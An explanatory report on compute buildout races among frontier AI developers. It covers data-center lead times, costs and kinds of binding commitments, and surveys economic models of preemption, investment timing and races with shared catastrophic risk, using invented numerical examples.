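# Compute buildout races among frontier AI developers and the effect of binding commitments

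## What is being built, and what counts as a commitment

Frontier AI developers train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They compete for customers, researchers and, increasingly, computing capacity, or compute. The first to open a very large data center can train a bigger model or serve more users while rivals wait for theirs. That wait lasts years, so developers and their suppliers sign contracts for most of the capacity long before it exists. They lease unfinished buildings, reserve gas turbines for the 2030s and promise to buy chips in bulk. These commitments may affect the race, because a company that must pay for capacity either way has little reason to delay it, and rivals that know about the obligation can plan around it.

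### Why the sites are so large, and who builds them

Training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 500 trillion trillion operations, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, if a frontier training run uses 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, one two years later would need the equivalent of 2.5 million. Running the finished models for users takes additional compute.

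The chips must exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 of them in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air can't remove that much heat, so liquid has to carry it from metal plates on the chips to large chillers or cooling towers outside the building. A developer could split a training run across several smaller sites to use spare power in different places. But Epoch AI tentatively expects single-site training to remain the norm until about late 2027, because a single site needs only one set of approvals and has fewer network links that can fail. Distance from users hardly matters, since a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Developers therefore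 build where electricity is available, and the industry measures sites in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts.

The largest AI data center running today, by Epoch AI's current count, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business and can supply 1,246 megawatts to its computing equipment. Next come a site in New Carlisle that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, and one in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Meta and Microsoft own the fourth and fifth. Hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, usually build for themselves, and some also rent capacity out. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent. At Abilene, a third company, the developer Crusoe, builds the campus. When OpenAI commits to capacity, it makes a promise to a supplier, which makes its own promises to landlords, utilities and chipmakers. If the AI company backs out, a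 company in the middle may still have to pay. Outsiders often can't tell who owes what because, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* says, the arrangement for a given site is often secret.

### From bare land to first use

A company finds land near power, applies for permits and asks a utility for a grid connection, which the utility has to study before it agrees. Builders then clear the ground and put up the shell. Crews install transformers, backup generators and cooling, followed by racks and chips. The operator usually switches the site on one building at a time. The table gives typical waits. The waits for power equipment come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a 2026 study by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and the rest come from two Epoch AI analyses of lead times and building speeds.

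| Step | Typical wait | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places | IEA |
| Gas turbines, for generating power on site | around 5 years | IEA |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | IEA |
| Construction of a large data center | 1 to 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Interior fit-out, racks and network, once the roof is on | about 150 days | Epoch AI |
| Chips, in lots of tens of thousands | about half a year | Epoch AI |

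The time needed to secure land and permits depends on the county and state, so there is no typical figure. Epoch AI measures build time only from the start of ground-clearing or construction.

These waits add up to well over a decade, but sites are finished much sooner because the waits overlap and buyers start the longest ones before they have a site. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to a full gigawatt, counting some dates that were still projections. xAI built its first Colossus in 122 days. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the twenty-year agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity from them, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The largest transformers can now take four years to arrive, and some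 firms pay a premium for a slot in a factory's schedule before they have settled on a location, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

Data centers also have ways around the grid queue. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that they may have to accept provisional connections, which the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain. Some generate their own power, as Abilene does in its first phase, but it is not clear that this saves time at scale. Turbines are scarce, and the IEA calculates that a site running on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses.

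The half-year wait for chips holds only if factories have chips to sell, and memory makers currently can't keep up with demand. The IEA's study puts the end of the shortage in late 2027 at the earliest, since a new factory takes about two years to start operating, and cites analysts who think current output of high-end memory can supply at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year. Until new factories open, a developer that signs a contract early mostly gets supplies ahead of other buyers, who then wait longer, so the contract does little to speed up the buildout overall. Over a longer period, the same contracts might add capacity, because suppliers expand when they can count on buyers.

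### What a gigawatt costs

In November 2025 Epoch AI put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, building, cooling, electrical equipment and labor. Its current methodology gives $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction. The newer figure is lower almost entirely because it is per gigawatt of IT power, which also includes the switches and management machines outside the servers and is about 1.14 times server power. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion. Per gigawatt of facility power, which adds cooling and electrical losses, both versions come to about $30 billion.

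Industry estimates vary more widely. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates per gigawatt of about $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein attributed the gap to Nvidia looking ahead to future chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from the manufacturer Foxconn of as much as $47 billion with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Foxconn's estimate includes 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion, leaving about $15 billion for everything else. That split is close to Epoch AI's, though the total is higher.

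About two-thirds of the money goes to equipment that is installed last. A company that has cleared the land and finished the shell has spent perhaps a third of the total cost, and it can still stop, wait or shrink the plan unless it has separately bound itself to buy the chips. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Crusoe cut its Goodnight project in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

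### A ladder of commitments

In news about data centers, "commitment" can mean anything from a press release to a paid invoice. The useful way to rank commitments is by what the company would lose if it canceled.

A developer that abandons an announced project loses only some reputation. Abandoning a request for a grid connection has often had little more consequence. The effect is visible in Texas, where the queue of large users waiting to connect, mostly data centers, grew from about 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA expects that many of these projects will never be built. Grid operators have begun to ask for larger upfront payments, which makes a request a stronger commitment.

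A letter of intent is a signed plan that usually obliges neither side to go ahead, although it may bind both to secrecy or to exclusive talks for a while. A party that withdraws loses what it spent on negotiations and some goodwill. An option is firmer, but it binds only the seller. The buyer pays for the right to purchase or lease later and loses only that fee if it lets the option lapse. Accountants sometimes treat an option as if it had already been exercised. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent, included a purchase option that it considered "reasonably certain to be exercised" in the $42.6 billion of future lease payments it disclosed in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

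A buyer who reserves a slot puts down a deposit and stands to lose it. The turbine maker GE Vernova (2026) had 116 GW of gas equipment under contract in July, including both firm orders and slot reservations. The total had reached 122 GW by October, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, which would mean the company had effectively sold out through 2032. How strongly a deposit binds a buyer depends on the market. Strazik also says, in MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, that new contracts cost 10% to 20% more than at the end of last year. In a market like that, a buyer whose contract lets it transfer its slot might lose nothing by leaving, and could even make a profit. In a slump, the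 buyer would lose the deposit, but that might still be cheaper than taking delivery.

A tenant that breaks a lease generally owes the remaining rent, less whatever the landlord recovers from someone else. At the end of 2025 the five largest US hyperscalers had committed to $969 billion in future lease payments, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier (Moody's Ratings (2026)). Morgan Stanley has since counted $1.1 trillion in leases yet to begin at the same five companies (Axios, *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026)). Leases that have not begun stay off the balance sheet because the tenant has not yet received the building. Many of the newer leases run for only five years, where 10 to 15 used to be normal, and landlords have asked for protection in return. GlobeSt (2026) describes guarantees under which the hyperscaler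 compensates the landlord if it stops using the site, so a shorter lease is not necessarily easier to leave.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses what it ordered, so walking away does not save it that amount. Axios also reports $1.7 trillion in purchase commitments across the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom. That figure should not be read as entirely take-or-pay, because contracts differ in how they treat delay, cancellation and resale, and a headline total combines strict contracts with lenient ones.

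Money already spent is at the top. The Japanese investor SoftBank has a contract with GE Vernova for slightly under 8 GW of equipment for a single site in Ohio. GE Vernova has collected more than half of the price, although it does not expect shipments to pick up until 2028 and 2029. Spent money doesn't oblige a company to continue, but it makes continuing cheaper because only the rest of the price is left to pay. Take-or-pay contracts instead make it expensive to stop. A company can still abandon a project after paying for half of the equipment, but it loses whatever it can't resell.

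### Building and holding back

The commitments on the ladder so far are commitments to build, which oblige a developer to pay for capacity or bring it into service. Some people who worry about the pace of AI want commitments to hold back, which would bind a developer not to exceed some limit, or not to build or train before a certain date or until a condition is met. In principle, these could have the same rungs. A developer could announce a limit, sign an agreement to observe it, or post a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the limit.

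Commitments to build and commitments to hold back differ most in how they are enforced. If a developer breaks a commitment to build, the supplier wants its money and can sue for it. Breaking a commitment to hold back harms rivals or the public, but the developer owes them no payment that they could sue for. A statute, a treaty or a contract among competitors has to create the legal claim.

The two kinds of commitment can also conflict. A 1 GW site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, according to an Epoch AI model that spreads the capital cost over the life of the equipment. Electricity makes up only about $0.6 billion of that in the model, so a developer that signs for a gigawatt and later agrees to leave it idle would still pay nearly the whole bill. Each commitment to build therefore makes holding back later more expensive. The conflict is milder if the limit applies only to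 training, since the developer could use the same chips to serve paying users.

The evidence bears on two main questions. The first is whether binding commitments change when developers build, making them build earlier, later or at the same time as their rivals. The answer depends partly on which date is used, because signing, breaking ground, first operation and the first full gigawatt can be years apart. Cause is also hard to establish, because a company that is eager to build will sign early, and its contract may only record a decision it had already made. The second question is whether rivals can see enough to rely on one another's commitments, in either direction. Announcements are easy to see but also easy to abandon. Leases and purchase contracts are much more binding, but outsiders mostly see them as company-wide totals in financial filings, without sites or opening dates. Satellite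 images can show a site's chillers, but by then the decision to build is usually years old.

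## Economic theory of investment timing

A firm that builds capacity early starts earning from it sooner but usually pays more for the equipment than if it had waited. Competition is another reason to build early, because the first firm to build can take customers from its rival. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for factories and new machines. In their models, a commitment to build can make the first site open later or earlier, depending on what the firms would have done without it.

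Two founding papers differ mainly in whether firms can revise their adoption dates in response to each other. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two firms that learn of a cost-cutting technology. Each chooses at the outset when to adopt it and keeps that date whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms watch each other and change their plans at any moment.

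When firms commit to adoption dates in advance, even identical firms adopt at different times. The first adopter gains more than the second, so it is willing to pay the higher early price, while the second waits for the price to fall. *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Reinganum, 1981) finds the same staggered pattern with any number of firms.

### An example with fixed dates

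The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms can each build one data center. A firm earns 10 a year if only it has built, 4 a year if both have, and nothing if it has not. Building costs 100 today, and the cost falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year. The discount rate is 10%.

A firm that waits a little longer saves 30% of the current cost per year because the price is falling, and another 10% because it keeps its money for longer. It gives up the profit it would have earned in the meantime. It should therefore build when

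yearly profit = 0.4 × current cost, where current cost = 100e^(−0.3t) and t is the year.

The first firm can earn 10 a year by building, so it builds when the cost has fallen to 25, at t = ln(4)/0.3, or year 4.6. The second can add only 4 a year by building, so it waits until the cost has fallen to 10, at t = ln(10)/0.3, or year 7.7. Discounted to today, the first firm's profits are worth 35.15 and its site costs 15.75, for a net value of 19.4. The second firm's profits are worth 18.57 and its site costs 4.64, for a net value of 13.9.

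The second firm would rather be first, but it can't profitably take its rival's place when dates are fixed. If it built in year 4.6 or slightly earlier, its rival would still open in year 4.6, and the two would share the market from then on. That would be worth about 9.4 to the second firm, less than the 13.9 it gets by waiting.

### The same firms when plans can change

Now suppose neither firm can bind itself. If firm A plans to build in year 4.6, firm B can build a month earlier. A's best reply is then to wait until year 7.7, so B collects almost the full 19.4. But A can foresee this and build earlier still, and so can B.

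The race toward earlier dates stops when leading is worth no more than following. If the first firm builds in year t and the second in year 7.7, that condition is

100(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−0.77)) + 40e^(−0.77) − 100e^(−0.4t) = 13.9.

The first term is the profit from being alone in the market, the second is the profit from sharing it later, and the third is the cost of the site, all discounted to today. The earliest solution is year 2.6. The second firm still builds in year 7.7, because it has no one left to race after its rival builds. The leader gains two more years alone, worth 14.1 today, but pays 19.6 more for its site. The leader's value therefore falls from 19.4 to 13.9, the same as the follower's. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization.

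*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) tests whether Fudenberg and Tirole's result depends on the odd assumption that firms can react within an instant. It lets the firms move only at set intervals, then shortens the intervals. The results approach Fudenberg and Tirole's, with each firm equally likely to lead.

### How a commitment changes the race

In the example, commitments to build delay the first opening by two years, because a committed firm will build even after a rival has opened early, which makes opening early unattractive. The commitment must still bind when a rival opens first, even though the firm would then regret having made it. A contract that lets the buyer postpone in that case would not produce this delay.

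Only one of the two firms needs to make a binding commitment. If it signs for year 4.6, the other still does best by waiting until year 7.7. The firm that signs gets 19.4 and its rival 13.9, so each would pay up to 5.5 to be the one that signs. Firms can therefore end up bidding for early reservations instead of racing to build, and opening their sites later than they otherwise would have. *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games* (Sun, 2025) also finds that a firm gains when it alone commits, in a model where products improve with time. In Sun's numerical case, though, the committed firm prefers to enter second, and both firms enter earlier than they would if both had committed.

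A commitment to hold back can have the same effect on the date of the first buildout. Suppose one firm binds itself not to build before year 7.7. Its rival no longer fears being overtaken and waits until year 4.6. The firm that held back gets 13.9, exactly what it would have got in the race. This result depends on the firms being identical. A firm with cheaper power or better models would lose by holding back, because the race would not have cancelled out all of its gain from building first.

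Milliou and Petrakis (2009), in *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition*, explain that the fixed-date model is the right one only when changing plans is prohibitively expensive or firms learn of each other's moves too late to respond. A long delay in detecting rivals' moves therefore has some of the same effects as a binding contract, even if no firm has promised anything.

### When fixed dates make firms build sooner

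Flexible plans do not always lead to a race. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt a new technology together at a late date. Flexibility makes this possible because each firm knows that if it adopted early, its rival would too.

One change to the example shows this. Each firm now starts with a business that earns 3 a year until either firm builds. That income drops to zero if only the firm's rival has built, and the new data center's profits replace it once the firm itself builds. The other numbers stay the same. With this change, building together adds only 1 a year to each firm's profit, so the best joint date is year 12.3. Waiting until then is worth 32.2 to each firm. A firm that built earlier could get at most 31.5, because its rival would respond by building in year 7.7.

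If the dates are fixed, joint waiting is no longer an equilibrium (a set of plans that no firm wants to change on its own). A firm whose rival can't open before year 12.3 does best by opening in year 5.8, and gets a payoff of 41.8. The firms therefore open in years 5.8 and 7.7 instead.

| Illustration | First opens | Second opens | Value to first | Value to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No existing business, dates fixed | 4.6 | 7.7 | 19.4 | 13.9 |
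| No existing business, plans can change | 2.6 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Existing business, dates fixed | 5.8 | 7.7 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| Existing business, plans can change, firms race | 2.6 | 7.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Existing business, plans can change, firms wait | 12.3 | 12.3 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

When the firms have an existing business, they may either race or wait together in equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which. A commitment to build delays the first opening if the firms would otherwise have raced, and brings it forward by more than six years if they would otherwise have waited. In simulations by Milliou and Petrakis, joint waiting was possible only when the new technology was a modest improvement, so it is unlikely for a developer that thinks the next data center will transform its business.

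### More than two firms

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, found that adding competitors beyond two does not make the first firm enter sooner in a market where firms compete on quantity. If a third firm joins the original example and each earns 2 a year once all three have built, the firms build in years 3.5, 6.0 and 10.0. The second firm hurries to build before the third, so the first has the market to itself for only two and a half years, and a lead that short doesn't justify paying as much to build first.

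With three firms, openings can also coincide without any agreement. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) solves the general problem by working backward from the last firm. Two consecutive openings merge when competition for the later place pushes it to a date before a firm would choose to take the earlier place if it had no rivals. This tends to happen when being one of two is nearly as profitable as being alone. If two firms in the example earn 8 each rather than 4, the first two open together in year 2.8 and the third still waits until year 10.0.

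If the construction record shows several developers opening large sites in the same quarter, they might be following a common signal, copying one another, or racing.

### Capacity as a threat

In the timing models, a firm chooses when to build a site of a given size. Older models examine how much capacity an established firm should build before a rival arrives. Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that an established firm can keep others out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it stands idle. The threat to use that capacity if a rival enters is credible partly because the investment is irreversible.

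Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, asked what the established firm would do with that capacity if the rival entered anyway. Suppose the market price is 130 minus total output, capacity for one unit costs 30, and running it costs another 10 (again invented numbers). If two firms choose at the same time, each builds 30 units and earns 900. If one firm builds first, it has already spent its 30 per unit when the rival decides, so it only has to cover the running cost of 10. It can credibly produce up to 50 units. Its best choice is 45, and the rival then builds 22.5. The first firm earns 1,012 and the rival earns 506.

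If the rival also has to pay a fixed cost of 600 to enter, it enters against 30 units but stays out against 45. Capacity beyond 50 units adds nothing to the threat, because the established firm wouldn't want to run it after entry. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of university lecture notes, identifies this as the flaw in Spence's argument. But in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000) found that idle capacity can deter entry when firms compete on price and need time to build.

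In these models, committing early to build makes a rival build less or not at all. The same logic applies to take-or-pay contracts for compute. A developer that must pay for unused capacity saves little by leaving chips idle, so its rivals should expect it to run them and cut prices if necessary.

Forward contracts, in which a firm sells output in advance at an agreed price, can have a similar effect. Allaz and Vila (1993), in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency*, showed that a firm that has sold part of its output forward loses less when the market price falls, so it produces more. In the market with the 130 price ceiling and no fixed cost, a firm that alone sells 22.5 units forward produces 45 and reduces its rival's output to 22.5, just as if it had built first. But the rival has the same incentive. When both sell forward, each produces 36 units instead of 30, the price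 falls from 70 to 58, and each firm's profit falls from 900 to 648. Neither firm can gain by being the only one not to sell forward. With more rounds of forward sales, the price approaches cost.

That result applies most directly to cloud companies that sell capacity years ahead. A developer that buys compute rather than selling it is closer to the firm in Dixit's model, which has already sunk its costs. Allaz and Vila also assume that each firm can see what the other has sold, which is impossible when contracts are secret.

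Fiercer competition also affects timing. If contracts cut each firm's profit in the shared market from 4 to 3 in the first data-center example, the second firm waits until year 8.6 to open. The leader then has the market to itself for longer, so the race to open first brings its opening forward to year 2.2. The two openings end up further apart.

### The value of waiting when profits are uncertain

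So far the firms have known their future profits exactly. Suppose instead that a site costs 50 and will earn either 10 or 4 a year, with equal chances, and that the firm will learn which in a year. Building now is worth 20 on average. Waiting is worth 22.7, because the firm then builds only if it learns the site will earn 10. If the firm signs a contract that obliges it to build, it gives up the difference of 2.7, which it would keep with an option to buy at the same price.

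Waiting for news about a market has no advantage if a rival is about to take that market. Economists use models of "real options" (the right, without the obligation, to make a physical investment) to weigh the value of waiting against the risk of losing the market to a rival. Grenadier (1996), in a study of property development, showed how developers who fear being overtaken can rationally build in a burst even as demand and property values fall, though this may look like irrational overbuilding.

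Rivalry may also prolong the wait. Weeds (2002) modeled two firms deciding when to start research that could win a patent. The firms race under some parameter values, but under others each holds back for fear of setting off a race, and they start later than a single firm would. Hoppe's (2002) survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes another reason to wait, which is that the second firm can learn from the first adopter's experience whether a technology works. The firms still race to be first when success is likely, but below a certain probability each would rather the other went first. A small drop in the odds of success to below that threshold can leave both firms better off because it ends a wasteful race.

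Firms can also respond by changing how much they build. In *Strategic Capacity Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman and Kort, 2015), each firm chooses both when to invest and how much to build. The first investor builds more than it otherwise would to delay the second firm's entry, which it cannot prevent. With moderate uncertainty, the race forces the first firm to invest so early that it builds only a small site, and the second firm builds a larger one.

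Repeated investment is closer to how developers add capacity, and racing is less harmful to them in that case. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that can expand repeatedly in a growing but uncertain market. When demand is volatile enough, the firms invest together at the date that is best for society. Racing also leaves their profits intact under many realistic conditions.

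### Which delivery years pay off

Uncertainty about prices is central to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), an analysis of AI hardware by the computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka. Matsuoka groups capacity by the year a company buys it and calculates, for each year, what share of the text a model processes would have to sell at premium prices for the hardware to break even. A realistic share is between 10% and 20%.

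The calculation starts from the cost of moving data out of a chip's memory, because the speed of this transfer limits how fast most models can produce text. A new buyer in 2026 pays about $0.174 per petabyte moved, while an owner of older chips that are already paid off pays $0.054. The new buyer's cost is 3.2 times as high because memory is near its peak price. The ratio falls to about 1.9 in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive, and rises again as today's fleets are paid off.

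Which purchases lose money depends on what happens to prices for the best models. If those prices hold steady, hardware bought in 2026 needs a premium share of 31% to break even, well above the realistic range, while hardware bought in 2028 and 2029 needs only 10% to 17%. If cheap models pull premium prices down, the 2028 and 2029 purchases are at risk of losing money, and their required share is 21% to 38% if the memory shortage also lasts. Only hardware bought in 2027 has a realistic required share in every case, at 8% to 11%.

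In real options terms, a developer that signs in 2026 for delivery in 2028 or 2029 gives up the chance to see which way prices go before committing. Matsuoka considers those deliveries the most exposed and notes that companies are already making final decisions on them. A purchase option or a right to cancel would be worth most for deliveries in those years.

The analysis is less useful for deciding when to build if a developer's rivals act on it too. Matsuoka takes each year's hardware prices as given, but if everyone tried to move deliveries to 2027, scarce suppliers could raise their prices or ration orders, which could remove much of that year's advantage. The results also depend on demand. Matsuoka estimates that the amount of text that models process must roughly double every year for four years for the announced buildout as a whole to pay off.

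### How well the assumptions fit AI compute

The timing models assume that costs fall, which is roughly true of chips over the long run. Matsuoka expects the hardware cost of a given amount of computation to fall by 25% a year if memory prices return to normal and by 10% if they don't. The 25% rate is close to the one in the illustration. At a continuous rate of 10%, the firms with fixed dates would build in years 6.9 and 16.1, and a race would bring the first opening forward to year 2.2. A slower decline in costs makes the race more wasteful, because the leader gives up more years of falling prices to stay ahead.

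Other parts of a data center are getting more expensive. Gas turbines cost more than they did a year ago, and contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. A firm that expects higher prices has reason to order early even if it has no rival.

Supplier scarcity also violates the assumption, shared by all the timing models, that the cost depends only on the date. When one developer reserves turbines or memory, the others wait longer or pay more. Matsuoka cites reports that OpenAI's Stargate program accounts for up to 40% of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. A large early order can therefore delay a rival directly, which makes preemption more attractive than in the illustration and gives a commitment to build some of the effect of Dixit's capacity threat.

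Most of the models ignore construction time. A developer that hears of a rival's site opening next spring can't respond by opening its own site first, in the winter. For the next two or three years, equipment orders and construction times roughly fix opening dates, as in Reinganum's model. Fudenberg and Tirole's race better describes capacity for the early 2030s, because developers can still reserve or abandon much of it. If so, a new contract affects the opening dates of distant sites more than those of sites already under construction.

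The models also treat building as a single irreversible act, whereas a developer builds a site in steps and spends most of the money on the last one. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite work by Mills (1988) showing that when a firm must invest in separate steps, a threat to build is costly to make, and the race no longer uses up all the profit from leading. Resale weakens commitments further, because a company that commits to capacity may not use it against its rivals. SpaceX's AI business, for example, has leased its entire Colossus 1 site to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month.

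At least five developers compete at the frontier, rather than two identical firms. Their costs differ, and some own shares in others. Amazon and Google both have stakes in Anthropic. Zormpas and Ruble (2021), in *The dynamics of preemptive and follower investments with overlapping ownership*, found that shared ownership can delay the second investor, which gives the first a longer lead and so intensifies the race to invest first. Hoppe's survey describes a model in which doubts about a rival's abilities instead slow the first investment and let the leader keep some of its advantage. Better information about competitors could therefore speed up the race.

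Profits are the hardest input to estimate. The models leave out any danger the race poses to everyone, and they assume each firm knows what a lead is worth. Nobody knows this for AI, and the results depend heavily on it. If a firm alone in the market earned 20 a year instead of the 10 in the original illustration, the firms with fixed dates would build in years 2.3 and 7.7. Without fixed dates, both would want to build immediately, at the full cost of 100.

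## Models of races with a shared danger

Unlike the models of investment timing, another group of models includes the harm that one firm's haste does to the others. In these models, firms race for a prize, and going faster raises the chance of a disaster that ruins all of them, whoever caused it. The models describe how fast firms develop AI, not how fast they build data centers. Most let a firm change speed instantly, and none follows a site through construction. The commitments in these models are mainly promises to hold back, such as by stopping, slowing down or spending more on safety.

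### When knowledge makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of the race. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus caution wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus the team's caution. Enmity measures how much a team dislikes losing to a rival that succeeds safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

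If two teams know both teams' capabilities, the weaker one can win only by cutting its caution below the leader's by more than the leader's lead in capability. This is worth doing if enmity times the leader's caution exceeds that lead. The leader can therefore set its caution as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the weaker team a reason to undercut it. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's caution is only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

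Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. The table shows the average risk for two teams in two invented cases.

| What the teams know | Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

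A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's sees extra caution as a fixed loss in its odds of winning, and in both cases that loss is too small to matter. Even in this model, the risk rises in both cases when teams learn their own capability, because a team that finds it is weak has to cut corners to stand a chance. Learning the rival's capability as well raises the risk in the first case and lowers it in the second, where a team that can see it is well ahead can be careful. The teams also choose only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond.

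### Resources, numbers and promises of caution

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share a fixed total of resources, a larger part goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer any disaster and would lose its chance of winning.

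Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that with few firms, more resources can make the race safer because developers can invest in safety as well as speed. A cap on compute could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms. Nobody has measured the quantities that would show whether today's five or so frontier developers count as few.

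In this model, if one firm can convince the others that it will move slowly and invest in safety, they slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The firm's promise has to be credible, because a firm that only announced caution would still gain by hurrying.

The effect of the number of competitors is not settled, however. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push a risky activity toward an unknown threshold beyond which none survives. All players end up at the same level of activity, and the range of possible levels depends only on the most reckless player. Adding competitors beyond two makes the group less reckless. If the model is right, a commitment to hold back achieves little unless the most reckless developer signs it.

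### A disaster that drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a shared disaster to the preemption model. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each firm, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The two payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

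follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same whether a firm leads or follows, so it cancels when the firm compares the two payoffs. The firm prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is safe with probability 0.8, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each firm 100, and the follower gets nothing. A firm prefers leading to following once AGI is worth 12.5, but deploying loses money on average unless AGI is worth at least 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If a disaster costs 1,000 instead, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and firms deploy no later than before.

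The race gets worse when a firm believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If a firm in the first example thinks its rival's AGI would be safe with probability 0.7 rather than 0.8, deploying first seems to save it an expected 10 in disaster costs. That covers the cost of deployment, so the firm would race to deploy even an AGI worth nothing. In this version, a larger potential disaster gives a firm that is worried about its rival more reason to hurry.

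Tan considers two binding arrangements that would hold firms back. In the first, a firm posts a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit has to reach 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe (200 in the example), to delay deployment until it benefits the two firms jointly. No company could post that much, though a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat. In the second, the firms agree to share the prize. Giving the follower 40% has the same effect in the example as the full deposit, and the required share never exceeds half.

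Better information has mixed effects in Tan's account. Reliable proof that a rival is far from ready lets the leader take its time. But if a lagging firm learns that its rival is about to succeed, it might rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other during the race. Each advances at the same speed until it stops, and a firm that stops can never restart. Disaster can occur only while the leading technology is still advancing, so once both firms have stopped, they keep their profits safely.

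If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. Continuing for a moment raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but exposes them to the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already. Neither firm continues past the point where the hazard equals the percentage gain, because each can stop there knowing that its rival will see this and, as the only firm still racing, will also prefer to stop. The firms may stop somewhat earlier, but never before a monopolist would.

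A lag in detecting that a rival has stopped weakens this logic. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps going and the danger persists. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. In the numerical example used by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. If time is measured in years, the average lag must exceed 15 years for this equilibrium to exist. With a hazard of 0.55, barely above the gain from continuing, the threshold is still 6 years, so firms that trust each other to be rational can tolerate slow detection.

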